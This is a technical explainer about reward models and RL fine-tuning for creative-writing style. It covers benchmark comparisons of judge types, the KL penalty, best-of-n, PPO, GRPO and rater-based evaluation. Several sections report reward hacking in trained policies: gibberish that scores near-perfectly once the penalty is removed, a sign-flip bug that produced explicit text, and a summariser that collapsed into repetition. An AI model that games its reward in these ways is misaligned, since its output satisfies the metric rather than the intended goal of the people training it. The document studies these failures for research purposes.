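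The 81.8% figure comes from one generative model tested in English. The same model scores 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two generative models score 56.8% and 62.5% in English. Averaged over both languages, the three generative models score about 65%, which is 12 points above the scalar models rather than the 29 in the paper's headline comparison. One scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, scores 62.6% in English, higher than two of the three generative models. Two of the generative models have the same number of parameters but differ by 25 points in English, about twice the average gap between generative and scalar models.

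The choice of models also limits the comparison. One of the scalar reward models, AceMath-7B, comes from a project on mathematical reasoning, so its 46.8% on English creative writing is weak evidence of how a scalar model trained on stories would do. Its English results also match those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a model nearly four times the size, in seven of eight genres, the average and the standard deviation. The two differ only on functional documents (48.0% and 49.0%). This looks like a copying error, which would mean that the true English results for one of the four scalar models are missing.

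The paper's warnings about wild swings between genres are based on small samples. AceMath-7B's accuracy falls to 18.2% on Chinese poetry, which the paper calls a catastrophic failure. Nearly all the Chinese poetry results are multiples of one eleventh, so the genre seems to have had about 11 pairs, although the paper says each category has at least 20. With 11 pairs, 18.2% would be two right answers.

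The claim that the pairs are matched in length is also doubtful. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 962 and 792, so a group of very long preferred texts accounts for much of the difference, but the pairs as a whole are still not matched. In Chinese, the averages are 1,874 and 1,458 characters or words, depending on how the researchers counted. A judge that favors long texts could score higher as a result. The paper gives no score for always picking the longer text, which would have shown how large this advantage could be. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and also describes them as length-matched.

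The benchmark supports caution about ready-made scalar reward models, since three of the four scored 53.1% or less in English. It doesn't show that scalar models are unable to learn a style, because nobody trained these four on the preferences in the test. It also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Among the prompted models, the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was only 0.08, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English. The strong generative result may come more from training on preferences than from the written reasoning.

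### Scalar, generative and prompted judges

Developers now have three main ways to score writing. A scalar reward model reads one text and returns a number. A generative reward model, which is trained on preferences, usually reads two texts, writes an analysis and picks the better one. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives a rubric (a written description of what to look for) but no further training.

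Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) compare the first two more cleanly in *Rewarding Creativity*, because they built both from the same language models. They started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories labelled by professional screenwriters. Gemini-2.5-Pro then analysed each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept the analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. About 1,400 pairs passed, roughly a third, whereas random guessing would have passed about a quarter. The researchers first trained the generative model to imitate these analyses. They then trained it on the remaining pairs and on others where several AI models had agreed, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

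On 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters, the generative models reached 64.5% to 68.3%, depending on size, and the scalar models 51.8% to 54.1%. The smallest generative model reached 58.2% even before the practice stage. With a sample this large, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The scalar baseline weakens the comparison, however, because a model trained for this task should do better than near chance. According to an appendix, the training preferences for both kinds of model came from AI annotators, which conflicts with the main text's account of human labels. The generative models also had the advantage of analyses written by Gemini, which contain much more information than a bare choice.

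*UniCreative* (2026) finds a much smaller difference. Its generative model, which writes criteria for each request before comparing two texts, agreed with the reference preferences 80.7% of the time. The best scalar models reached about 78% on the same benchmark.

| Test | Scalar | Generative | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Correctness*, English | 46.8–62.6% | 56.8–81.8% | 46.4–68.7% |
| Li and colleagues | 51.8–54.1% | 64.5–68.3% | 60.0–62.0% |
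| *UniCreative* | about 78% | 80.7% | 73.1% |

The rows use different texts and different raters, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The best generative model scores highest in every row, with a lead that ranges from under 3 points to 13. Whether scalar models or prompted judges score higher varies by row. The prompted judges were all models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In a study of feedback on stories, scalar models matched human ratings slightly better than prompted judges did. To train a model to write useful comments for authors, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, fitted three small scalar models to human ratings of 1,920 comments. The first scored whether a comment addressed the story's biggest problem (priority), the second whether it was specific to the story, and the third whether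 following it would improve the story (actionability). The combined score had a correlation of 0.43 with new human ratings of overall constructiveness. Three much larger language models, voting on which of two comments was better, reached 0.38. The difference is modest, and the scalar models had been trained on closely related ratings, but they took far less compute to run. Raters agreed only weakly with each other (0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect), which limits how high any correlation could go.

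Accuracy also depends on which texts are in the test. *StoryAlign* (2026), which builds reward models for stories, tested a widely used method of scoring stories with a language model. The method picked the preferred story 94% of the time when both stories came from language models and 54% of the time when one came from a person. A reward model for a policy mostly ranks that policy's own texts, so the higher figure may be closer to its accuracy in use. That figure would mislead anyone who planned to use the same model to compare the policy with human authors.

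### Accuracy is not the same as usefulness in training

All these figures come from fixed sets of texts, but during training a reward model has to score the outputs of a policy that keeps changing. Li and colleagues trained two otherwise identical story writers, one with their generative reward model and the other with their scalar one. People preferred the first writer's stories in 62.7% of comparisons, so in this case the more accurate reward model was also more useful for training.

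Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a more accurate judge can also produce a worse policy. They trained some judges of creative writing to write out their reasoning and others to give only a verdict. As a stand-in for human taste, they used a large reference judge trained on Reddit votes for stories, where it predicted the more popular of two stories 79% of the time. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the answer-only judges did at every size tested. But when the researchers used the judges as rewards, the reference judge rated the policies trained with answer-only judges higher in seven of eight matched settings.

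In one of these settings, the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters. The policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at a rating of 961, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. Some half-trained reasoning judges also worked better as reward models than the finished ones, even though they were less accurate.

This result may not generalise. The reference was an answer-only judge, trained by the same method as the judges that won, and may share their preferences. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive, and no people rated the stories. The researchers also trained the two versions differently, so the written reasoning may not explain the result. Still, in this experiment, picking the most accurate judge would have led to the worse policy by the researchers' own standard.

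### Cost and openness to inspection

A strong argument for the scalar model is that it takes less computation than a generative one. The 2019 policy needed two million scores, and the reward model had to read at most 88 tokens for each. If a generative model wrote 300 tokens of analysis per verdict, it would have to write 600 million tokens for two million verdicts, and twice that if it judged every pair in both orders. *CREward* trained its scalar models partly to avoid the expense of running a large prompted judge.

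A judge that compares two texts also needs an extra step to turn its verdicts into rewards. Li and colleagues sampled several stories for the same prompt, picked one at random as a reference, and gave each of the others +1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. A story slightly better than the reference gets the same reward as one that is far better, and all the rewards depend on which story was picked as the reference.

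A generative or prompted judge gives reasons that people can read. If a judge meant to reward physical detail praises a continuation for its "rich inner conflict", the developer knows that something is wrong. These reasons are not fully reliable, though. In the practice stage used by Li and colleagues, the reward depended only on the final verdict, so a model could receive the full reward for a correct choice with an irrelevant explanation.

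A scalar model outputs a score without an explanation, but it is easy to experiment on. A researcher can make thousands of small edits, such as replacing "wet wool" with "wool" or moving a sentence, and immediately see how each one changes the score. The model also has no order bias, because it scores each text separately.

Stahl and colleagues show that scalar rewards are also easier to inspect when each criterion has its own. When they trained only on the priority score, that score rose to 0.969 out of 1 on one collection of stories, the highest of any version they compared. Yet a panel of AI judges ranked the resulting comments last of eight versions on that collection and on one of the two others. Training on actionability alone gave the best ranking on all three collections, and human raters also preferred its comments to those from the full combination. With a single combined score,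 the researchers could not have traced the effect to one criterion. For descriptiveness, separate scores for sight, sound and smell would show whether a policy was improving by adding only one kind of detail.

### Rubrics

The main advantage of a prompted judge is that its criterion is written as text, which anyone can edit. A developer who gave it the 2019 instructions for raters and noticed that it rewarded details from the wrong scene could add a line about relevance the same afternoon, whereas a scalar reward model would need new comparisons. A rubric can also define each grade, as the four-step imagery scale described earlier does, and require the judge to quote each physical detail before giving a score, so that a reader can check the count.

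The wording of the question can decide whether a prompted judge works at all. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) asked language models at several stages of training which of two stories was "more creative". In a pilot for its test of basic competence, "creative" failed and "better" worked, so the study switched to "better". Its judges included base models that can't follow instructions, so the effect may be smaller in a modern assistant. But "descriptive" is as open to interpretation as "creative", and a prompted judge receives none of the labelled examples that helped the 2019 raters understand the word.

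This also affects how to interpret the weak results of prompted judges in *Beyond Correctness*. Their instructions were to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance. The human raters had the written grades and training mentioned earlier, and separate standards for each genre. This difference in preparation may explain part of the gap between the judges and the raters.

In *UniCreative*, the judge generates its own criteria for each request. This suits a general writing assistant, since a eulogy and an advertisement should be judged differently, but it is less suitable for training a single quality. If the criteria favored restraint in one excerpt and lush detail in another, the policy would be trained on two definitions of descriptiveness.

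For scoring the vividness of short continuations, a scalar model trained on comparisons of that quality is still a reasonable first choice. Vividness is a narrow quality, and the model takes little enough compute to score every sample. The evidence for generative models comes from whole stories, where a judge has to weigh plot, character and pacing against each other. A prompted judge with a good rubric is still useful for checking the scalar model. It can rate a few hundred continuations, and people can read the ones where the two models' ratings differ most.

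### Checks to run before training

The 2019 paper evaluates the policies but gives no separate accuracy for the descriptiveness reward model. Testing the reward model before training a policy with it takes little effort and can reveal problems that are harder to trace afterward.

- Keep at least 500 comparisons out of training and measure accuracy on them, which gives a margin of about four points either way. Judge the result against how often raters agree with each other, since 50% can be close to the ceiling for four-way choices.
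- See how well a trivial rule does on the same comparisons, such as choosing the continuation with the most words or the most adjectives. If it nearly matches the reward model, the model may have learned little else.
- Write pairs that separate the quality from its usual companions. "The inn smelled of wet wool" should outscore "The inn had changed hands twice since the war", and a sentence about a wet street should not lose to a dull one that mentions eyes.
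- Shuffle the sentences of some texts. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* accepts a judge only if it prefers the intact story in at least 80% of such pairs. A descriptiveness model may fail, because its raters had no instruction about coherence, and the failure would show how much the KL penalty has to do.
- Test on texts from several sources, including the highest-scoring of many samples from the base model. These are closest to what the policy will write as it improves.
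- If the judge compares two texts, run every pair in both orders. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains generative reward models with critiques written by people, does this for 2,480 pairs of stories and averages the accuracy. Count how often the verdict changes as well, because the average hides it.
- If two reward models pass, train a short policy on each and let raters compare the results. The findings of Raychev and colleagues suggest that accuracy alone can pick the wrong one.

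## Training the language model against the reward

A policy that trained on the reward model's score alone would drift toward whatever text scores highest, however odd. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained theirs on the score minus the KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

β sets the penalty per nat of the logarithm. Suppose a continuation scores 2.0 and the policy has moved about 6 nats toward it. At β = 0.15 the penalty is 0.9, which leaves a reward of 1.1. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 3.0, and the reward falls to −1.0. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm over continuations sampled from the policy, so the average penalty is β times the KL divergence.

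### What the penalty does

The penalty keeps the policy's writing varied, keeps it within the range where the reward model's scores mean something, and supplies the coherence that raters were not asked to judge. Splitting it into two terms shows how:

−β · KL(π, ρ) = β · H(π) + β · E[ log ρ(y|x) ]

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many continuations. This term encourages variety. Without any penalty, a policy could get the highest average reward by writing the same top-scoring continuation every time it was given an excerpt. The other term encourages text to which the base model assigns high probability. This keeps the policy close to the kind of text that raters compared and favours continuations that follow from the excerpt.

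So for descriptiveness, the penalty is part of the goal as well as a precaution. But the coherence it supplies is only as good as GPT-2's. In the Ailia example, the untrained model also brought in a stranger, "Ailios", so staying close to that model would not reliably keep Kaya out of the scene.

### Training without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test that used the Amazon review classifier as the reward. They printed two continuations for each of three excerpts, and all six were essentially the same string, even after an excerpt in which a speaker wonders whether a man was really on an aircraft that exploded: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave this policy's text an average score of about 8.0 in log odds, equivalent to a 99.97% probability of being a favourable review. It had learned from real reviews, so it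 had not learned to mark down strings of words that no reviewer would write.

They also tried adding only an entropy term to the reward model's score, with a target of 30 nats. The continuations now differed a little from one another, but they were still gibberish ("Love this ride instantly" recurs in them) and scored just as high. The term that refers to the base model is therefore needed to keep the text in English. The paper has no such samples for descriptiveness, but there is little reason to expect that reward model to have done better, since it had seen only fairly fluent text from GPT-2.

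### The best possible policy

For any β, we can work out which policy earns the highest penalised reward. Writing r as β · log exp(r/β) brings both terms under one logarithm:

E[R] = −β · E[ log( π(y|x) / ( ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

The values in the denominator do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

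Substituting this into the first equation leaves

E[R] = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the reward is highest when π equals π*. This best policy multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Ziegler and colleagues state this result without deriving it. Direct preference optimization, a later method that uses no separate reward model, starts from the same formula.

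Suppose an excerpt has only three possible continuations.

| Continuation | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat dialogue | 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| One plain detail | 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Vivid detail | 3 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 1.55 | 2.74 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.68 | 2.37 |

At β = 1, the three multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. Multiplying the base probabilities by them gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, which add up to 2.38, and dividing by that sum gives the column in the table. Each further gain in reward requires more drift. The first 1.15 points add 0.68 nats, and the next 1.20 add another 1.69. A policy that always wrote the vivid continuation would have an average reward of 3 and a KL divergence of 3.00 nats. At β = 1 its penalised reward would be close to zero, which is worse than the base model's 0.40.

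Under this formula, the odds between two continuations change by a factor of exp(score difference / β). Adding the same amount to every score for an excerpt therefore has no effect, so it does no harm that comparisons leave this amount undetermined. But at β = 0.15, a lead of about 2.1 points offsets odds of a million to one against a continuation in the base model. The penalty may therefore not keep out strange text that the reward model overrates by two standard deviations.

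### The sign error

In one run of the sentiment task, a coding error taught the policy to write what raters liked least. In the account of Ziegler and colleagues, a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. This makes most sense if "the reward" means the whole of R. Reversing R pays the policy to leave the base model, which leads to gibberish. Reversing the penalty a second time puts it right again, and what remains is

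−r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The best policy for this objective is proportional to ρ · exp(−r/β), so it favors fluent text with low scores. Under the sentiment instructions, sexually explicit text scored lowest, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop the assembly line, which would let any rater stop a run.

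The same bug in a descriptiveness run would probably produce flat, abstract sentences. The bug might take longer to notice because these sentences wouldn't offend anyone. Plotting the raw score separately from the penalty would expose it, because in a working run the average score rises above the base model's average of zero.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model to improve text without training the policy. The base model writes n continuations, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score.

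We can measure how far this moves the output from the base model. Let u be the share of the base model's continuations that score lower than a given one. For a single random continuation, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n it bunches near 1, with density n · uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u is −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore

KL = E[ log( n · uⁿ⁻¹ ) ] = log n + (n − 1) · E[ log u ] = log n − (n − 1)/n

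| n | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,100 | 6.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

The derivation assumes that no two samples tie, and ties make the true divergence smaller. In the example with three continuations, the best of four samples has probabilities of 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19, which gives a divergence of 0.46 nats, below the 0.64 in the table.

The 2019 target of 6 nats for descriptiveness allows as much drift as picking the best of about 1,100 continuations. The raters had read 20,000 continuations from the base model, and we would expect only about 18 of those to be in the top 1 in 1,100, so the ratings provided little direct evidence about texts as extreme as those the reward model would select.

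Best-of-n earns nearly as much reward as the best possible policy with the same KL divergence from the base model. If the scores for an excerpt follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,100 samples scores about 3.3 on average, while the best possible policy at 6 nats averages about 3.5. Every text best-of-n returns is also a sample from the base model, so it won't produce strings like "easily easily easily" unless the base model already does.

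The drawback is that every answer requires many samples. After about 1,800 excerpts, best-of-1,100 would have sampled as many continuations as the entire 2019 training run, and it would still need 1,100 more for each new excerpt. Best-of-n sampling suits small jobs and is a good test before training. If people do not prefer the best of 64 samples to an ordinary one, training a policy on the same scores is unlikely to help.

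### How PPO changes the policy

Nobody can compute the best policy directly for real text, because Z is a sum over more than 10¹¹² possible continuations of 24 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues moved toward it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that takes many small steps:

1. The program draws 1,024 excerpts, and the policy writes one continuation for each.
2. The reward model scores the continuations, and the program subtracts the KL charge token by token.
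3. An extra output on the policy network, called the value function, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is how much better things turned out than this prediction.
4. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. Once a token's probability has moved by more than 20% in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no benefit. This limit is called clipping.
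5. After four passes over the batch, the program throws it away and draws a new one.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a detailed study of the released code, illustrates the second step with an example. The excerpt is the word "usually" and the continuation is ", he would". After one update, the log probabilities of the continuation's three tokens have changed by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64. With β = 0.15 and a score of 0.4, the tokens receive rewards of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.30. The comma receives a small positive reward because it has become less probable, and "would" receives less than the full 0.4 because it has become 89% more probable. The score is added only at the last token, and the value function has to learn which earlier tokens make a high score likely. The write-up omits the minus sign in front of β, so anyone who copied its formula would reward the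 policy for drifting.

Clipping restrains how much the model changes with any one batch. Without the KL penalty, which restrains the model's total distance from the base model, many small clipped steps could still end in gibberish.

Training on the two million continuations took about 1,950 batches and 7,800 updates, over ten times as many updates as the reward model had. The base model in the penalty was GPT-2 trained on books, with its temperature lowered to 0.7. The lower temperature shifts probability toward tokens that were already likely, which makes the samples more conventional. When Hugging Face left this adjustment out of the probability calculation in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance fell.

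After two million continuations, PPO's reward was still well below the best possible at the same KL divergence, though much longer training closed most of the gap. Ziegler and colleagues measured this on a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, using the review classifier as a known reward. They estimated the best policy by sampling many continuations from the base model and weighting each by exp(r/β). They couldn't make the comparison at larger divergences, because almost none of the base model's samples resemble what the best policy would write.

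### Choosing the size of the penalty

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the base model, which made the results hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed the distance in their style experiments, at 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment, and adjusted β after each batch to reach it:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

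new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 6 nats and the policy has reached 9, the error is 0.5. The limit cuts this to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At 5.4 nats, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. These small changes keep one unusual batch from upsetting the run, but 35 batches in a row with errors above the limit would double β. At the start of training the divergence is zero, so β shrinks and lets the policy move.

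According to Hugging Face, the released code starts β at 0.15 and uses a target of 6 nats for both tasks. The paper's 10 nats for sentiment may apply only to its larger model. Neither source explains why 6 nats is right for descriptiveness. Choosing a target means trading some coherence for vividness, and whether a given distance keeps quality from falling has to be tested.

### GRPO, a common successor

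Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 in work on mathematics. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, a method for training on creative writing, chose it because PPO has to train a value function and GRPO does not. GRPO has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

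advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The four continuations from the reward model example have scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.7. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.68, so their advantages are 1.40, 0.22, −0.22 and −1.40. The update makes the first two more probable and the last two less probable.

GRPO suits a reward model trained on comparisons because it only compares scores for continuations of the same excerpt. Under PPO, the value function has to learn which excerpts get high scores whatever the continuation.

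Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise, because scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produce the same advantages as scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If all four continuations are equally vivid, the policy learns as strongly from noise in their scores as it would from real differences. If the scores are identical, it learns nothing. Every token in an answer also shares the same advantage, which matters little over 24 tokens but makes it hard to tell which parts of a whole story raised or lowered the score.

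Researchers have since proposed several fixes. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, credits one variant, Dr. GRPO, with removing a bias toward longer answers, which would be especially troublesome with a reward that counts physical details. Another variant, GSPO, applies the correction for changed probabilities to whole answers instead of single tokens. Verma's experiments use rewards that a program can check, so they don't show how these variants behave with a learned reward for style.

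### Adding requirements other than style

When a reward model scores only one quality, only the KL penalty limits changes in everything else. Liao and colleagues checked other requirements directly. In their example, a user wants an advertising slogan that starts with "X" and has no more than 15 words. A slogan that follows these rules scores 8.9 for writing quality, but one that breaks them scores 9.0, so a policy trained on writing quality alone would learn to favor the slogan that breaks the rules.

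Their writing reward model learned from 200,000 human comparisons. A separate language model turned each request into a checklist and passed an answer only if it met every item. Averaging the two signals would not settle the matter, because a well-written answer that broke a rule could still end up above the group's mean and become more probable. RLMR therefore subtracts a penalty, δ, from every answer that fails the check, and makes it just large enough to put them all below the mean:

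δ ≥ ( n · r_max + n · γ − Σ rᵢ ) / ( n − k )

Here n is the number of answers, k is how many failed, r_max is the best original score among the failures, and γ is the required distance below the mean. In the paper's example, three answers have scores totalling 19, and the one that fails has a score of 8. With γ = 1, δ is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The failed answer's score drops from 8 to 4 and the mean drops from 6.3 to 5, so the score is now 1 below the mean.

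The lower mean also helps mediocre answers. An answer that obeys the rules and scores 5.5 would have been below the old mean but is above the new one, so training would now encourage it. If every answer fails, n − k is zero and no penalty can work. The researchers discard such groups, along with groups whose scores are all very high or all very low.

The table compares several rewards used to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model. The first two columns show how versions of Claude judged the model's writing, and the last two show how well it follows instructions.

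| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Checks only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Average of both | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR, no discarding | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

Training on the writing reward alone improved the writing but made the model worse at following instructions (its WritingBench score is 6.35 in the paper's text but 7.05 in the table). RLMR improved both. The last two rows suggest that most of the improvement in following instructions came from the penalty, and most of the gain on WritingBench came from discarding uninformative groups. Training on checks alone still gave the best ComplexBench score, and with a small DeepSeek model, RLMR scored slightly lower on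 that benchmark than simple averaging. Human experts who compared pairs of answers gave RLMR a win rate of 72.75%.

For descriptiveness, the check could be whether a continuation brings in a character or place that doesn't fit the excerpt. A continuation like the one about Kaya would then lose its reward however vivid it was, and the KL penalty would no longer be the only thing keeping continuations relevant. Judging relevance is harder than counting 15 words, so the check would need testing against human judgments first.

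### When to collect the comparisons

The 2019 experiments used two schedules for collecting human comparisons. In offline collection, raters compared only continuations from the base model, before policy training began. In online collection, they also compared continuations from the policy as it trained, so that the reward model could learn from the kind of text it was now scoring.

Under the online schedule, the system requested 75% of the additional comparisons in the first half of training. It paused whenever the raters fell behind. It fitted the reward model 20 times, each time starting from the base model and using every comparison collected by then.

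For descriptiveness, raters preferred the online policy for 52% of 1,024 excerpts and the offline policy for 48%, a gap that chance alone could produce. For sentiment, they were evenly split. But for summaries, they preferred the online policy on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the paper's table, although its introduction gives 71% for the posts.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that offline collection may have been enough for style because the style tasks needed so little data. Text length may also matter. A 24-token continuation at 6 nats from the base model can't differ much from what raters have seen, whereas a summary of up to 75 tokens has more room for errors that never appeared in the first comparisons. The offline summarisers, for example, often got facts wrong.

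Online collection was also hard to run. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training could stop the whole system, and the researchers often had to switch back to offline collection to find it. They concluded that future work should collect comparisons in batches. Raters judge a first batch from the base model, the researchers fit a reward model and train a policy against that fixed model, and raters then judge a second batch from the new policy. OpenAI planned to refit the reward model from scratch after each batch, which takes little compute because there are few human comparisons. Batches also give raters days instead of minutes to return their judgements, and let the researchers choose the texts for which the reward model's predictions are least certain.

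The paper recommends batched training without testing it, citing earlier work on dialogue in which batched and online training performed about equally well in simulation. For descriptiveness, it makes sense to start with one offline batch and add a second if people find faults in the policy's text that the reward model misses.

### Attempts to reproduce the 2019 results

Hugging Face rebuilt the released code in modern software and obtained nearly identical learning curves for both sentiment and descriptiveness. This is good evidence that the published training procedure raises the reward as described. The reproduction compared training curves and did not ask new raters to judge the text, so it did not test the 86% win rate. It also had to replace some of the original data, which had been lost or corrupted.

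The rebuilding revealed a difference in how PyTorch and the older TensorFlow code implement Adam, the standard method for turning gradients into updates. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant. PyTorch applies that constant differently, so the same setting gives larger steps early in training. After two passes in one test, the largest increase in any token's probability was 81% in PyTorch and 23% in the original. With a larger GPT-2, the KL divergence in one run spiked to 17.5 nats against a target of 6. Adapting Adam to the TensorFlow formula brought the updates close to the original's.

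The summarisation results did not reproduce. ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, another version of the same study, includes a failed summary that mostly repeats "We're dating now". The reward model gave it 2.09, and the penalty for drifting 19.45 nats subtracted only 0.59. That implies a β of about 0.03, far too low to deter the policy once the reward model had mistakenly scored such text so highly. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, later reproduced a newer OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, and their models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. They wrote their own training code, so their success does not show what went wrong with the 2019 version.

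The released code also failed in a use its designers had not planned for. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an attempt, from November 2019 to January 2020, to improve a small GPT-2 that wrote folk tunes as text. The author compared about 7,400 pairs of tunes by ear, in effect following a batched schedule of some 23 rounds of rating and training. In a final blind test, the author preferred the trained model's tune in 93 of 210 pairs, or 44% (the page gives 46%), so the training had brought no improvement.

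One obstacle was the fixed reward of −1 for a continuation without a full stop. Folk tunes in this notation rarely contain one, so nearly every sample received −1, and the policy had nothing to learn from until the author removed the rule. After that, the policy repeatedly collapsed into generating tunes made of the same few notes. The author suspected that the reward model was too weak, partly because each pair consisted of two unrelated tunes. In 2019, raters compared continuations of the same excerpt, which differ in fewer ways, so each choice is easier to learn from. The reward model was also trained on more than twice as many automatic ratings as human ones, many of them for tunes that would not play, and may have learned to detect broken notation rather than good music.

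The KL target of 6 nats did not carry over either. The tunes were 256 tokens long, so it allowed only about 0.02 nats per token, a tenth of the allowance for 24-token continuations. After finding that this stopped the model from exploring, the author raised the target to 25 nats. The author later strengthened the penalty again, but training still failed, with a long steady period and a sudden collapse instead of a gradual decline.

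## Judging the result with human raters

Ziegler and colleagues tested their style policies on 1,024 BookCorpus excerpts that they had kept out of training. For each excerpt, three raters each saw four continuations in random order, two from each of the models under comparison, and chose the best. The model chosen by the majority won the excerpt. The policies trained on 5,000 comparisons beat the base model on 86% of excerpts for descriptiveness and 88% for sentiment, where random choices would give 50%.

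A majority vote can make a preference look stronger than it is in any one rater. If each rater votes independently for the trained policy with probability p, the policy wins the majority with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This equals 86% when p is about 0.765. The paper reports only the majority verdicts, so a single rater may have preferred the descriptive policy's text about three times in four. If raters mostly agreed on each excerpt, whether for or against the policy's text, its share of individual votes would be closer to 86%.

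### Sampling error and the missing error bars

With 1,024 excerpts, the standard error of the descriptiveness result is

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 1,024) ≈ 0.011

Doubling this gives a margin of about 2 points either way, so the range is roughly 84% to 88%. The margin for sentiment is about the same.

Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless left error bars off their chart. The calculation estimates only how much the 86% might change if the same two models continued another 1,024 passages. It doesn't account for how the score might change if the researchers retrained the policy with a different random seed. They considered this the largest source of variation and had no estimate of it.

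The researchers' summarisation results suggest that luck in training can have a large effect. A policy trained on 60,000 comparisons beat one trained on 15,000 for 79% of Reddit posts, but beat one trained on 30,000 for only 40%. More data should not make a policy worse, and 40% is over six standard errors below an even split, so the choice of posts can't explain it. The researchers suspected noise. If the cause was luck in training, such luck can move a win rate by ten points or more. A shift of that size would still leave the descriptiveness policy well ahead of the base model, but it would obscure the small differences between policies trained on different amounts of data.

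Repeating the runs would have been expensive. Comparing a single pair of models took three votes on each of 1,024 excerpts, or 3,072 judgments, which is more than half the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

### The same raters trained and tested the policy

The raters behind the 86% figure came from the same Scale AI pool that had supplied the training comparisons. OpenAI disclosed this next to the figures in its announcement, and the paper calls this way of evaluating a model "perilous".

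Suppose many raters tend to pick any continuation that mentions a character's eyes. The reward model learns this habit from their choices, and the policy learns to write about eyes. When the same raters judge the policy, they pick its text for the same reason, which raises its win rate. A high win rate therefore shows that the reward model and the policy have fitted these raters' judgments, but not that the judgments capture what the researchers wanted.

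The raters preferred one policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts, but the researchers, who read both, disagreed. The paper reports no second panel for descriptiveness, so nobody knows how much the 86% would have changed with other readers.

Raters were asked to choose the most vividly descriptive continuation, so the 86% does not measure whether they would rather have read it. The base model was also easy to beat, since nothing had directed it toward vividness.

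### A close reading of the samples

Because of these doubts, Ziegler and colleagues printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves. For descriptiveness, they printed three excerpts, each with three continuations from the base model and three from the trained policy. They drew both the excerpts and the continuations at random, so the samples are more informative than a selection of the best would be.

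In the Ailia excerpt, all three of the base model's continuations contain speech, but none of the policy's do, so nobody in them answers Ailia's question about whether it is safe to travel.

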